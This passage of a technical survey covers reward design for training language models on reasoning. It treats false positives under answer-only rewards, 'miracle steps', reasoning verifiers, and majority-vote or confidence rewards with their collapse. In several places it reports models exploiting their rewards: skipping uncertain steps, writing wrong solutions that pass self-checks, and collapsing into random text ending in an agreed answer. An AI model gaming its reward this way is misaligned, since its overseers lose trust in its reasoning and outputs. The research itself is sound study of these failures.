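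### What a filter does to the mix

Three numbers determine how many such solutions reach the training set. Let $q$ be the share of the model's solutions to a problem that are sound, $a$ the probability that a sound solution passes the filter, and $b$ the probability that an unsound one does. Of everything the model writes, a share $qa$ is sound and passes, and a share $(1-q)b$ is unsound and passes. The sound share of what the filter keeps is therefore

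$$\frac{qa}{qa+(1-q)b}$$

The table works out three cases, assuming that sound solutions always pass ($a = 1$).

| Problem | Sound before filtering ($q$) | Unsound but right ($b$) | Sound after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four answer options | 30% | 25% | 63% |
| Answer hard to guess | 30% | 2% | 96% |
| Answer hard to guess, problem much harder | 2% | 2% | 51% |

Unsound solutions are more common in the training data when answers are easy to guess or problems are hard. With four answer options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, and more than a third of the training solutions are unsound. With an open-ended answer, lucky guesses are rare, so very few of the solutions are unsound if the model is fairly good at the problem. On the much harder problem, lucky guesses are just as rare, but the model also seldom reasons soundly, so about half of the solutions that pass are unsound.

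The filter multiplies the ratio of sound to unsound solutions by $a/b$, which is 4 for the four-option question and 50 for the others. Drawing more samples doesn't change the resulting ratio for a given problem, because it adds both kinds of solution in the same proportion. But it does bring in problems that the model rarely solves, and their accepted solutions are the least likely to be sound. An overly strict format check does less harm. For example, a string comparison may reject "4pi" because the answer key has "4π". This loses data but leaves the ratio unchanged, because it rejects sound and unsound solutions at the same rate.

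Multiple-choice questions can hide basic mistakes. *ContextRL* (2026) includes a physics question about a picture of two pairs of magnets. The model misidentified one repelling pair as attracting but still chose the right option.

### How common false positives are

In 2022 Google researchers read solutions by Minerva, a language model trained on mathematical text, to 100 MATH questions, 20 from each of five difficulty levels. Among the solutions with right answers, the share with wrong reasoning was 10% or less on the three easier levels, 15% on the fourth and 30% on the hardest. The average, weighted by how often Minerva was right, was 8%. The 30% figure comes from a handful of solutions, but the researchers estimated the same rate for another group of rare successes, where the majority of 256 samples was wrong and a single sample was right.

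In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found higher rates in newer models. They used Qwen3-32B to check right-answer solutions from three models, the largest being Llama 3.3 70B, and it flagged flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of them. Flaws were most common on problems that the model seldom solved, as the formula predicts. Wang and colleagues had 18 experts mark solutions to university-level science and engineering problems, and 17% had a right answer but a faulty derivation. But the experts saw only solutions on which an automatic judge had given inconsistent verdicts over eight tries, so the rate for ordinary solutions may differ.

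These percentages are only roughly comparable because they come from different problems and use different definitions of a flaw. Ding and colleagues also noticed that many automatic judges flag trivial issues, such as an unsimplified fraction.

### Miracle steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on final answers alone. Four annotators then examined the model's false positives (right answers reached by flawed reasoning) on four mathematics benchmarks and sorted the flaws into six types.

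| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected condition | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6s | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares the rule true for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct x = 1003 after confused working | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
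| Irrelevant error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these flaws are worse to learn from than others. Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero is careless but usually works, while crossing out digits almost never gives the right answer.

In a miracle step, the model gives a correct result without deriving it. On a problem about finding all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation, the model tried two pairs that failed, then wrote down the correct pair, checked it for n = 1 and stated that it was the only solution.

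To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues had the model give a final answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right one for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other false positives. This points to memorisation, though Mang and colleagues describe the link only as a correlation.

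A model that has memorized an answer can give it after unsound reasoning, even if the answer would be impossible to guess. Suppose 30% of the model's solutions are sound ($q$ = 0.3) and 80% of the unsound ones still end in the memorized answer. Filtering for correct answers then leaves a training set that is only 35% sound, hardly better than no filter.

The leading models of 2025 had the problem too. Mang and colleagues tested them on 32 questions that their own small model had answered correctly only through bad reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them through bad reasoning, and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them through bad reasoning.

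### Checking the code and the arithmetic

The weakest remedy beyond checking the final answer is to look for signs that the answer didn't come from the solution's steps. Chen and colleagues needed such a check for AlphaMath because of cases like a problem that asks for the sum of all positive integers whose least common multiple with 20 is 60. The model wrote Python code that crashed, and every attempted repair crashed too, yet its last step gave the correct answer, 126.

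AlphaMath's filter discards any solution whose code fails at every step. It sorts the rest into three levels and favors higher levels when selecting training examples. The second level exists because a correct answer can differ from the code's output. For example, when the model was asked how many times a parabola crosses the y-axis, its Python code solved an equation and returned two complex numbers, and the model correctly answered zero. The third level contains all remaining solutions, which can still enter the training set.

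A solution whose program printed 2πr as the area of the circle would still reach the top level, because the output would match the final answer.

Recomputing the written steps is stricter. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, describes a filter called Verified Self-Improvement (VSI), which requires the gold answer and three other things:

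- At least 80% of the sums that the software can read, such as "9 × 5 = 45", must be right when it recomputes them.
- A named quantity must not change by more than half between steps that are far apart.
- Counts of people or objects must be whole numbers and not negative, and parts should add up to their total where the software can tell.

Zhang trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on GSM8K for five rounds and sampled eight solutions per problem in each round. The model started at 80.5% on GSM8K and 45.5% on MATH-500.

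| Filter | Solutions kept, round 1 | Best GSM8K score | GSM8K after round 5 | MATH-500 after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one random solution per problem) | 13% | 82.1% | 73.2% | 41.4% |
| Majority answer | 80% | 86.1% | 85.1% | 48.0% |
| Gold answer | 78% | 86.6% | 85.8% | 46.2% |
| VSI | 52% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 51.2% |

VSI rejected about 34% of the solutions that had the right answer. It was the only filter in the table with accuracy still rising in the fifth round, which fits Zhang's view that small errors accumulate when a model keeps training on them. VSI's final lead over the outcome filter was about 69 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, too many to attribute to chance in the test. Zhang also trained the model to prefer solutions that passed VSI over right-answer solutions that failed it, which added only 0.2 points.

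The result still needs repeating, because it comes from one 4-billion-parameter model on easy arithmetic. Zhang's test also cut solutions off at 2,048 tokens, while the training solutions had at most 1,536, so some of the improvement under every filter could come from learning to finish within the limit. Zhang also didn't compare the results with training on a random two-thirds of the outcome-filtered solutions, which would have shown whether a smaller training set helps by itself.

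The checks are looser than their name suggests. A solution with five readable sums can pass with one wrong. A solution with no readable sums passes the arithmetic check automatically. About 22% of right-answer solutions in the first round had none, because the software can't parse phrases such as "five times three". The circle solution would also pass, because 2π × 2 is 4π and recomputation detects only errors in calculation, not the use of the wrong calculation.

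### Graders that read the reasoning

A model that reads the whole solution can notice a wrong formula. Wang and colleagues ran RLVR on two Qwen3 base models and rewarded a solution only if its final answer was right and GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, judged the derivation sound. For comparison, they had the same grader check only the answers. Grading the reasoning as well as the answer raised the average on seven benchmarks from 37.1% to 41.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for the 14-billion-parameter model, but the larger model's score on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, fell from 41.3% to 31.6%.

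The grader caught only 46% of the false positives that the experts had marked. These cases were hard for it because Wang and colleagues had selected solutions on which this same model wavered. Four models built specifically to compare answers caught between 5% and 12%. The grader is still useful at 46%. If it cuts $b$ from 25% to 13.5% and never rejects a sound solution, the sound share for the four-option question rises from 63% to 76%.

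Ding and colleagues trained a much smaller grader, with 4 billion parameters, on error labels from Qwen3-32B. Because a grader can often guess correctly whether a solution is flawed without finding the error, they deducted part of the reward when it placed the error at the wrong step.

They also found that penalizing false positives from the start slows early progress. As a compromise, they gave a sound solution a reward of 1, a wrong answer −1 and a false positive 0. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so whether training reinforces a false positive depends on the other solutions in the group. Early in training, a group of ten might have one sound solution, one false positive and eight wrong answers. The average reward is then −0.7, so training reinforces the false positive. Later, the group might have seven sound solutions, one false positive and two wrong answers. This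 raises the average to +0.5, so training discourages the false positive. With this reward, the model reached higher accuracy and produced fewer flawed solutions, and training took less than 20% longer.

Ding and colleagues also tried a finer-grained reward, the share of steps that were correct before the first error, but it did worse. The model learned to skip steps it was unsure of, and progress soon stalled. DeepSeek's researchers had encountered the same weakness in process reward models, and *VeriGate* (2026) adds that such graders can be biased. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that step scores may favour fluent solutions that are wrong. It therefore uses the scores only to compare solutions whose final answers are both right or both wrong.

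To make grading easier, Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, write a marking scheme for each problem, and trained a small grader to score solutions from 0 to 10 against it. They then repeated their reinforcement learning with this score in place of the outcome reward. On AIME 2024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 solutions had both a right answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, but irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions were longer, leaving more room for small slips.

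The effect is large, but the method relies on a stronger model. Gemini wrote the marking schemes, supplied the scores used to train the grader, and judged the final results. Mang and colleagues checked Gemini's verdicts by hand and found no bias towards their method. They could not afford the experiment that would separate the benefit of marking schemes from that of having Gemini as a teacher. Among solutions that the small grader gave a perfect 10, 17.6% were still false positives.

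Rewarding the reasoning can also make a model check its answers more often on problems it already solves. *PAPO* (2026) compares two models on competition problems that both got right. The model trained with a reward for its reasoning explicitly checked its answer, for example by substituting it back into the problem, 47.7% of the time, compared with 22.7% for the model trained on outcomes alone.

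It may be possible to train a grader without a stronger model's labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes having the grader write out a check of a solution's steps, then predict whether the final answer is right, and training it only on that prediction. A check that finds real errors tends to lead to a correct prediction, so the grader gets better at checking steps without step labels. But when a solution reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning (a false positive), a grader that spots the flaw and predicts that the answer is wrong loses its reward, while one that overlooks the flaw is rewarded.

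### Formal proof

A proof checker such as Lean reduces $b$ to zero for the statement it is given. Every proof that passes is then sound however small $q$ is, even if it was the only success in a million tries. This is the only remedy here that makes hard problems safe to train on, and it is also why systems that write their own problems often rely on proof checkers.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) groups the proof checker Lean with unit tests for programs, because both run what the model wrote. Tests are much weaker, since they try only some inputs, and a program with the expected outputs written into it can pass. Formal proof is vulnerable to errors in translating the problem. If the formal version is accidentally easier than the original, the checker will accept a proof of the easier one. Most word problems and science questions have no formal version.

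### The case for the answer key alone

Some researchers think that outcome rewards already do most of this work. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a theorem to this effect for GRPO. It uses the same quantities as the filter formula. If the group of solutions is large and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, the average advantages are

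$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-q)(a-b)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-q(a-b)}{\sigma}$$

Whenever $a$ is greater than $b$, the first average is positive and the second is negative, so training makes sound reasoning more common without anyone reading it. For the four-option question, the averages are +1.05 and −0.45. *Checking the Checkers* derives the same difference, $a-b$, as the factor by which a checker's mistakes shrink the gap in average reward between good and bad solutions.

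Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K, a version of pass@k that counts a solution as correct only if its reasoning is sound and its answer is right. A small DeepSeek model judged every solution three times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its DAPO-trained version on both metrics. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one as k grew and sometimes overtook it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 samples.

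Many of the base model's late successes were false positives. One AIME problem concerns a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola. The base model assumed the rhombus was a square, misplaced the intersection of its diagonals, and still got the correct answer, 480.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training and found that, among solutions with right answers, the share with sound reasoning rose from the first steps onwards. This is good evidence that outcome rewards can improve reasoning, but the trained model's advantage over the base model was unclear on MATH-500 and on AMC 2023, another school competition, where the base model soon found sound solutions too. It had no advantage on a set of mostly free-form science problems. The judge model also has only 8 billion parameters and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same solution. After 180 training steps, the trained model answered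 nearly all of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial fraction of those solutions still had flawed reasoning.

Wen and colleagues accept that $a$ may not always exceed $b$, because a model can have a wrong habit that happens to give right answers. But training can preserve bad reasoning even when $a$ does exceed $b$. The theorem is about the average advantage of all unsound solutions, which is negative mostly because of those with wrong answers. A false positive gets the same positive advantage as a sound solution in its group.

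Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are sound, 20% use a miracle step that always leads to the right answer, and 60% are wrong. Then $a$, the chance that a sound solution reaches the right answer, is 1, and $b$, the same chance for an unsound solution, is 0.25, so the theorem applies. Training raises the first two kinds at the same rate until the wrong answers are gone. Sound solutions rise from 20% to 50%, as the theorem predicts, and accuracy rises from 40% to 100%, but half of the right answers are still false positives, the same share as at the start. Because $b$ has risen to 1, training no longer favours sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues expect $b$ to fall during training instead.

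Ding and colleagues saw something close to this example when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on outcome rewards. Accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of the solutions with right answers were still flawed. They used the same collection of problems as Wen and colleagues, but a different judge and model. The model may matter most, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete many benchmark problems from memory, and when a model can recall more answers, outcome rewards have more miracle steps to reinforce.

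## Training without an answer key

Training can reinforce bad reasoning even with an answer key, and without one it can also reinforce wrong answers. Researchers working without a key have mainly based the reward on agreement among samples or on the model's confidence.

### Agreement and confidence

To measure agreement, the model writes many solutions to a problem, and the software takes the most common final answer, $\hat a$, as the pseudo-label. A solution $y$ then earns the reward

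$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ ends in } \hat a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) applies this reward to the test questions. The model trains on them without their answers and then is tested on them. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same reward mainly on separate training problems and called the method Self-Rewarded Training (SRT). R-Zero also labels problems by vote, but it writes the problems itself.

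Confidence rewards look at the model's next-token probabilities instead. One version is

$$r(y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the solution. The entropy $H$ is zero when the model is certain of the next token and large when many tokens seem about equally likely. Solutions that the model wrote with little uncertainty therefore earn the most. Other versions use the probability of the whole solution, or self-certainty, which measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform. Confidence rewards don't need final answers that software can extract and compare, as voting does.

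Either signal can help only if the model judges solutions better than it writes them, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. In Countdown, for example, finding an expression that reaches the target can take many attempts, but checking one takes a single calculation. Shafayat and colleagues rely on a similar gap in voting, because the majority answer is usually more accurate than a single sample. This gap closes as training proceeds, and once all the samples agree, the vote is no better than any one of them.

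A model can also use the gap by checking its solutions directly. He et al. had two small Qwen3 base models judge their own Countdown solutions and used the verdicts as rewards. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the models learned to write wrong solutions that passed. Accuracy then recovered, and both models ended well ahead of versions trained on an entropy reward. The smaller base model improved with only one of two wordings of the checking instruction, while a version already trained to follow instructions improved with both.

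### How much voting helped

The table shows accuracy before and after TTRL, as Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, report it.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% → 36.4% | 12.5% → 71.7% | 50.4% → 88.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.8% → 7.5% | 4.2% → 16.9% | 4.4% → 40.0% |
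| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.0% → 13.3% | 19.4% → 31.3% | 43.9% → 61.6% |

These gains are too large to come entirely from new mathematical ability. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained only on the 30 AIME problems, its MATH-500 score still rose to 65.5%, a gain about four fifths as large as the one from training on MATH-500 itself. Thirty problems without answers can't teach enough mathematics to explain that gain. Liao and colleagues limited solutions to 2,560 tokens, so the models probably learned in part to finish within that limit and to state answers in the expected form. The Qwen2.5-Math scores on MATH-500 should also be read with caution because a larger model in that family had very probably memorised many of the problems.

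Shafayat and colleagues compared SRT with training on gold answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on held-out problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. At its best, SRT roughly doubled the base model's average accuracy with each training set. With 12,000 MATH problems or 919 older AIME problems, it matched the best scores from gold-answer training. With DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 competition problems, it matched gold-answer training at first, but its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final score from gold-answer training, and then fell.

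### Sharpening

Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer to a problem with probability 0.45, the right answer with probability 0.35 and other answers with probability 0.20. The wrong answer wins the vote, and each update doubles its odds, $p/(1-p)$.

| Updates | Wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
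| 3 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The right answer loses most of its probability in three updates, though it started only 10 points behind. If the right answer had started ahead, the same updates would have made the model more accurate.

He and colleagues derive this behaviour from a standard form of the reinforcement learning objective, which maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from the current model. If an update goes all the way to the optimum, the probability $p$ of the majority answer becomes $p'$, where

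$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Doubling the odds corresponds to $\beta$ of about 1.44. They prove that if the process continues, all the probability ends up on the answer that had the majority at the start. The solutions that reach this answer keep their original probabilities relative to each other, so the vote doesn't favour good reasoning over bad reasoning that leads to the same answer. He and colleagues extend the analysis to confidence rewards.

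The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more probable. The first assumption is reasonable when the vote has many samples, but doubtful when it has few and two answers are close. The second does not ensure that the probability reaches 1, because it could level off earlier if the increases keep shrinking. Real updates also go only part of the way to the optimum, so the odds grow more slowly than the formula predicts.

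Larger votes only follow the model's preference more closely. Wang and colleagues, in their analysis of majority-vote labels, put a limit on the remaining sampling error for problems with two possible answers. If the model is right with probability $\rho$, a vote of $m$ samples disagrees with the model's settled preference with probability at most

$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

At $\rho$ = 0.6, the chance that the vote is wrong is at most 28% with 64 samples and at most 0.6% with 256. At $\rho$ = 0.4, the same limits apply to the chance that the vote is right.

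To observe sharpening directly, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 problems separately, using an entropy reward. On 22 of them, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already favored, whether right or wrong. Its favored answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

### Rise and fall

He and colleagues then trained the same model on the whole DAPO set with five rewards: the majority vote, self-certainty, two versions of entropy and the probability of the whole solution. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five. They varied the sampling temperature, the number of samples, the batch size for each update and the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but nearly all of these changes only made the fall come earlier or later. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps,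 or four passes through the data.

The form of the collapse depended on the reward. The whole-solution reward multiplies token probabilities, which favours short texts, so the model's solutions became too brief. The entropy rewards average entropy over tokens, which favours predictable text, so the model padded its solutions with repetition. The vote and self-certainty rewards kept working longest.

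In SRT, Shafayat and colleagues found that the collapsed model wrote essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost any problem. These responses earn the full reward because their final answers all agree.

Accuracy can fall like this only if updates on some problems change the answers to others, an effect the theorem leaves out. In the extreme case, the model gives every problem the same answer. If each problem instead settled on its own starting majority answer, accuracy would rise to that of the starting majority vote and stay there.

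How soon the vote's rewards become unreliable depends on the base model. He et al. tracked how often these rewards matched those based on gold answers. The match rate collapsed by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and was near zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It stayed above 80% throughout for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on worked solutions.

Training on small datasets avoids the collapse. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on subsets of DAPO, and the model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They think a model can settle on answers to a few dozen problems without changing much overall, and they found that it drifted about twice as far from the starting model with 512 problems as with 32. Shafayat et al. add that the updates stop once a model gives a consistent answer to every training problem. A large set keeps supplying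 problems on which the model's sampled answers still differ. This helps explain why TTRL is fairly safe from collapse on a test of 30 or 40 questions.

He and colleagues also used the timing of the collapse to predict how much a base model would gain from ordinary RLVR. They defined the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which the match rate between vote rewards and gold rewards falls below 1%. Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more. The Model Collapse Step predicted the gain better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 did, and measuring it used 5.6 times fewer tokens than running RLVR on every model.

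The measure is promising, but it was tested on only seven models. In the fastest version of the test, three collapsed by step 22 and the other four lasted past step 100, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between these two groups. He and colleagues describe the measure as needing no gold answers, but finding the collapse step as they define it requires an answer key, because the match rate compares rewards with those based on gold answers.

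### Why wrong votes often do little harm

One experiment by He and colleagues seems to contradict the sharpening account. They chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong and trained the model using its majority answers as pseudo-labels. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was right, yet the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at a whole batch instead of one problem. All problems share the model's parameters, and the software adds up their gradients before each update. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The rest came from the other problems, so a wrong label barely affects even its own problem. On 76 problems in one batch, Qwen3-4B-Base's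 most common answer was wrong, but the update from the votes still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

They split the update from votes into two parts:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

Here $G_{\text{gold}}$ is the update that gold answers would have produced from the same solutions. The shrinkage $\lambda$ is the fraction of that update lost by using votes instead, and it only makes the step smaller. The misdirection $E_\perp$ is a vector at right angles to $G_{\text{gold}}$, and it changes the direction of the step.

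The size of the misdirection depends on whether the errors on different problems point the same way. Let $B$ be the number of problems in the batch and $\varepsilon$ the fraction with a wrong majority. Let $\rho_e$ be the average alignment between the errors on different problems, and $\rho_g$ the average alignment between their gold gradients. If errors and gold gradients are about equally large, the ratio $R$ of the misdirection to the gold update is given by

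$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\rho_g}$$

Suppose 30% of the majorities are wrong and $\rho_g$ is 0.022, the value Wilson and colleagues measured on problems with a correct majority. If the errors are unrelated ($\rho_e$ = 0), $R$ is 0.21 for a batch of 256 and 0.02 for a batch a hundred times larger. If the errors are as aligned as the gold gradients, $R$ is 0.35 for the smaller batch and 0.30 for the larger one. A larger batch averages out unrelated errors but can't remove an error that the problems share.

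The errors in real votes were almost unrelated to one another. On Qwen3-4B-Base, they were 30 to 60 times less aligned than the gold gradients, about the same as under a random reward. On five Qwen and Llama models, after a correction for sampling noise, the expected updates from votes and from gold answers pointed in the same direction, with a cosine of 1 within the margin of error.

To separate the effect of the number of errors from that of their pattern, Wilson and colleagues took gold rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and flipped some from right to wrong or wrong to right. They chose the flips either at random or by a rule applied to every problem, which flipped the rewards for the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones. The table shows the corrected cosine between each resulting update and the unflipped gold update, which can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error.

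| Rewards flipped | At random | By the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

When the rule flipped 30% of the rewards, the update pointed slightly away from the gold direction. Flipping 30% at random left the direction intact, though that estimate was too noisy for a margin of error. Wilson and colleagues also prove that random flips with probability $\varepsilon$ multiply the expected update by $1-2\varepsilon$, so at 30% the expected update keeps its direction but is only 40% as large.

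Confidence rewards do worse than votes on this test because they favour the same type of text on every problem. A reward based on self-certainty had a cosine of 0.90. With a correction for length, the cosine was 0.97 on this model but only 0.76 to 0.79 on two instruction-tuned Llama models.

The shared update also helps on new problems. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of training on votes from other problems, 13 of these majority answers had become correct, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would change. Sharpening each problem separately would not have changed any of them.

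Over a whole run, votes still improved the model less than gold answers did. After 20 steps, majority accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with gold answers. In an earlier comparison on the hardest problems, doubling the batch did not close the gap. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors in successive steps were slightly aligned, so they accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would. Their training runs used only one model, from a family that can improve even under random rewards.

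### Which answer a question settles on

A good average update doesn't guarantee a good outcome for each question. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied which answer a model ends up giving when it trains repeatedly on the same questions. They used multiple-choice questions with ten options and had the model answer with a single letter. They counted a question as locked in once one letter reached a probability of 95%. In the sets they kept training for 300 steps, the model's answer didn't later change on any of the 1,792 locked questions.

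The starting leader doesn't always win. In the earlier example, with the wrong answer at 0.45 and the right one at 0.35, the right answer gets more votes than the wrong one in about 30% of eight-sample votes. A few such results early in training can reverse the order, and after that the reward widens the new leader's advantage. Hwang and colleagues derive a formula for the chance that the runner-up wins:

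$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

Here $\zeta_0$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two largest initial probabilities, $\eta$ is the effective size of a training step, $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In one illustration, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. According to the formula, doubling $\zeta_0$ or using steps a quarter as large would reduce that to about 15%. Smaller steps help the leader because a few unusual votes then move the probabilities less.

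The formula predicted real outcomes badly because it treats each answer as if the model could adjust it separately. In a real network, lowering the probability of a third answer can also lower that of one of the two leading answers, and this often determines which of the two wins. Hwang and colleagues measured these links between answers before training and used them to simulate each run.

The researchers fixed the simulation's predictions before training began. For one group of about 2,000 runs, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.149, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%. A statistical model fitted afterwards to the actual outcomes did worse, at about 0.224. The simulation ranked questions well, but its probabilities were too extreme for some models and not extreme enough for another.

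Hwang and colleagues and Wilson and colleagues agree that questions with shared parameters affect each other. When Hwang and colleagues trained 64 questions together, the answer that led at the start won on 68% of them, close to the predicted 67%, compared with 83% when each question was trained alone. Wilson and colleagues compare the direction of one update over many problems, while Hwang and colleagues predict where each question ends up after many updates. A model can therefore improve in general while settling on wrong answers to particular questions, as in the experiment with 32 wrong majorities.

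Together they don't explain the whole process, though. Hwang and colleagues studied single-letter answers without written reasoning, and Wilson and colleagues analysed only about 20 steps. Neither study covers the later collapse on large datasets.

Wrong votes do seem to cause that collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on votes, and accuracy rose and then fell sharply. When they used gold answers to remove the problems with wrong votes, the same training remained stable. The findings could be reconciled if errors start out unrelated and become shared as training continues. Giving every problem the same answer is a shared error of this kind, but nobody has yet measured how widely errors are shared through a full collapse.

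### Checking answers with tools

Shafayat and colleagues tested some simple ways to prevent collapse. Holding out 1% of the DAPO problems, with gold answers, was enough to show when to stop training, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test. Setting all the labels before training, by majority vote among the base model's answers, also kept accuracy stable because the model couldn't change its labels as it trained. Training only on the one-third of problems with the clearest majorities prevented collapse for three passes through the data and matched training on the full set with gold answers.

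Liao and colleagues instead tried to correct the votes. A second language model translates each solution into a short Python program, and an interpreter runs it. If the output matches the solution's final answer, the solution counts as five votes instead of one. Suppose six solutions give a wrong answer and three give the right one. If two of the three pass the check and none of the six do, the right answer wins by 11 votes to 6.

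This improved on TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models and three tests, and each model's average gain was between 1.5 and 2.9 points. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. With 16 samples per problem, the same model scored 20.0%, still more than it did with TTRL and 64 samples, and used 60% fewer tokens.

The checker was right about only 73% to 75% of solutions, because the translation into code can go wrong. Liao and colleagues therefore gave verified solutions extra votes, which was more reliable than discarding all the others. They argue that the gain comes from verification and not from the second model's knowledge, and two of their three comparisons support this. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct kept nearly all of the gain when they wrote the checking code themselves. But Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached only 16.7% that way, so most of its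 five-point gain depended on the second model, which specialised in code.

A tool helps most when majority voting fails but the tool can check solutions exactly. On knights-and-knaves logic puzzles, training on majority votes with TTRL lowered a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%. When a logic solver checked the solutions, accuracy rose to 78.5%.

### Penalising uncertain votes

Many problems have no such tool, but the vote itself contains more information than its winner. Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, make three changes to the voting reward:

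- Every answer that appears among the samples serves as a pseudo-label, with a weight that grows with its share of the votes.
- If even the most common answer has too few votes, the software treats all the solutions as wrong and makes each of them less likely.
- Problems on which the base model's samples disagreed count for less throughout training.

The change to the weights lets a correct answer still count when it has only a minority of the votes. The penalty pushes the model to try something else when it has no clear answer. The software calculates the problem weights once, from the base model, so growing agreement during training can't inflate them.

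Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on 14,000 DAPO problems, averaged 51.0% on six tests with RESTRAIN, 42.2% with TTRL and 51.4% with gold answers. RESTRAIN nearly matched gold answers because of MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions, on which it scored 80.9% and training on gold answers scored 73.7%. On the four mathematics tests alone, TTRL averaged 40.0%, RESTRAIN 46.1% and gold answers 49.0%, so RESTRAIN closed about two thirds of the gap between TTRL and gold answers. With a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had extra mathematical pre-training, it closed a little over half of the gap across all six tests.

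The largest gain in the RESTRAIN abstract, 140.7% on AIME 2025, is relative to TTRL rather than the base model. RESTRAIN scored 6.5%, compared with 2.7% for TTRL.

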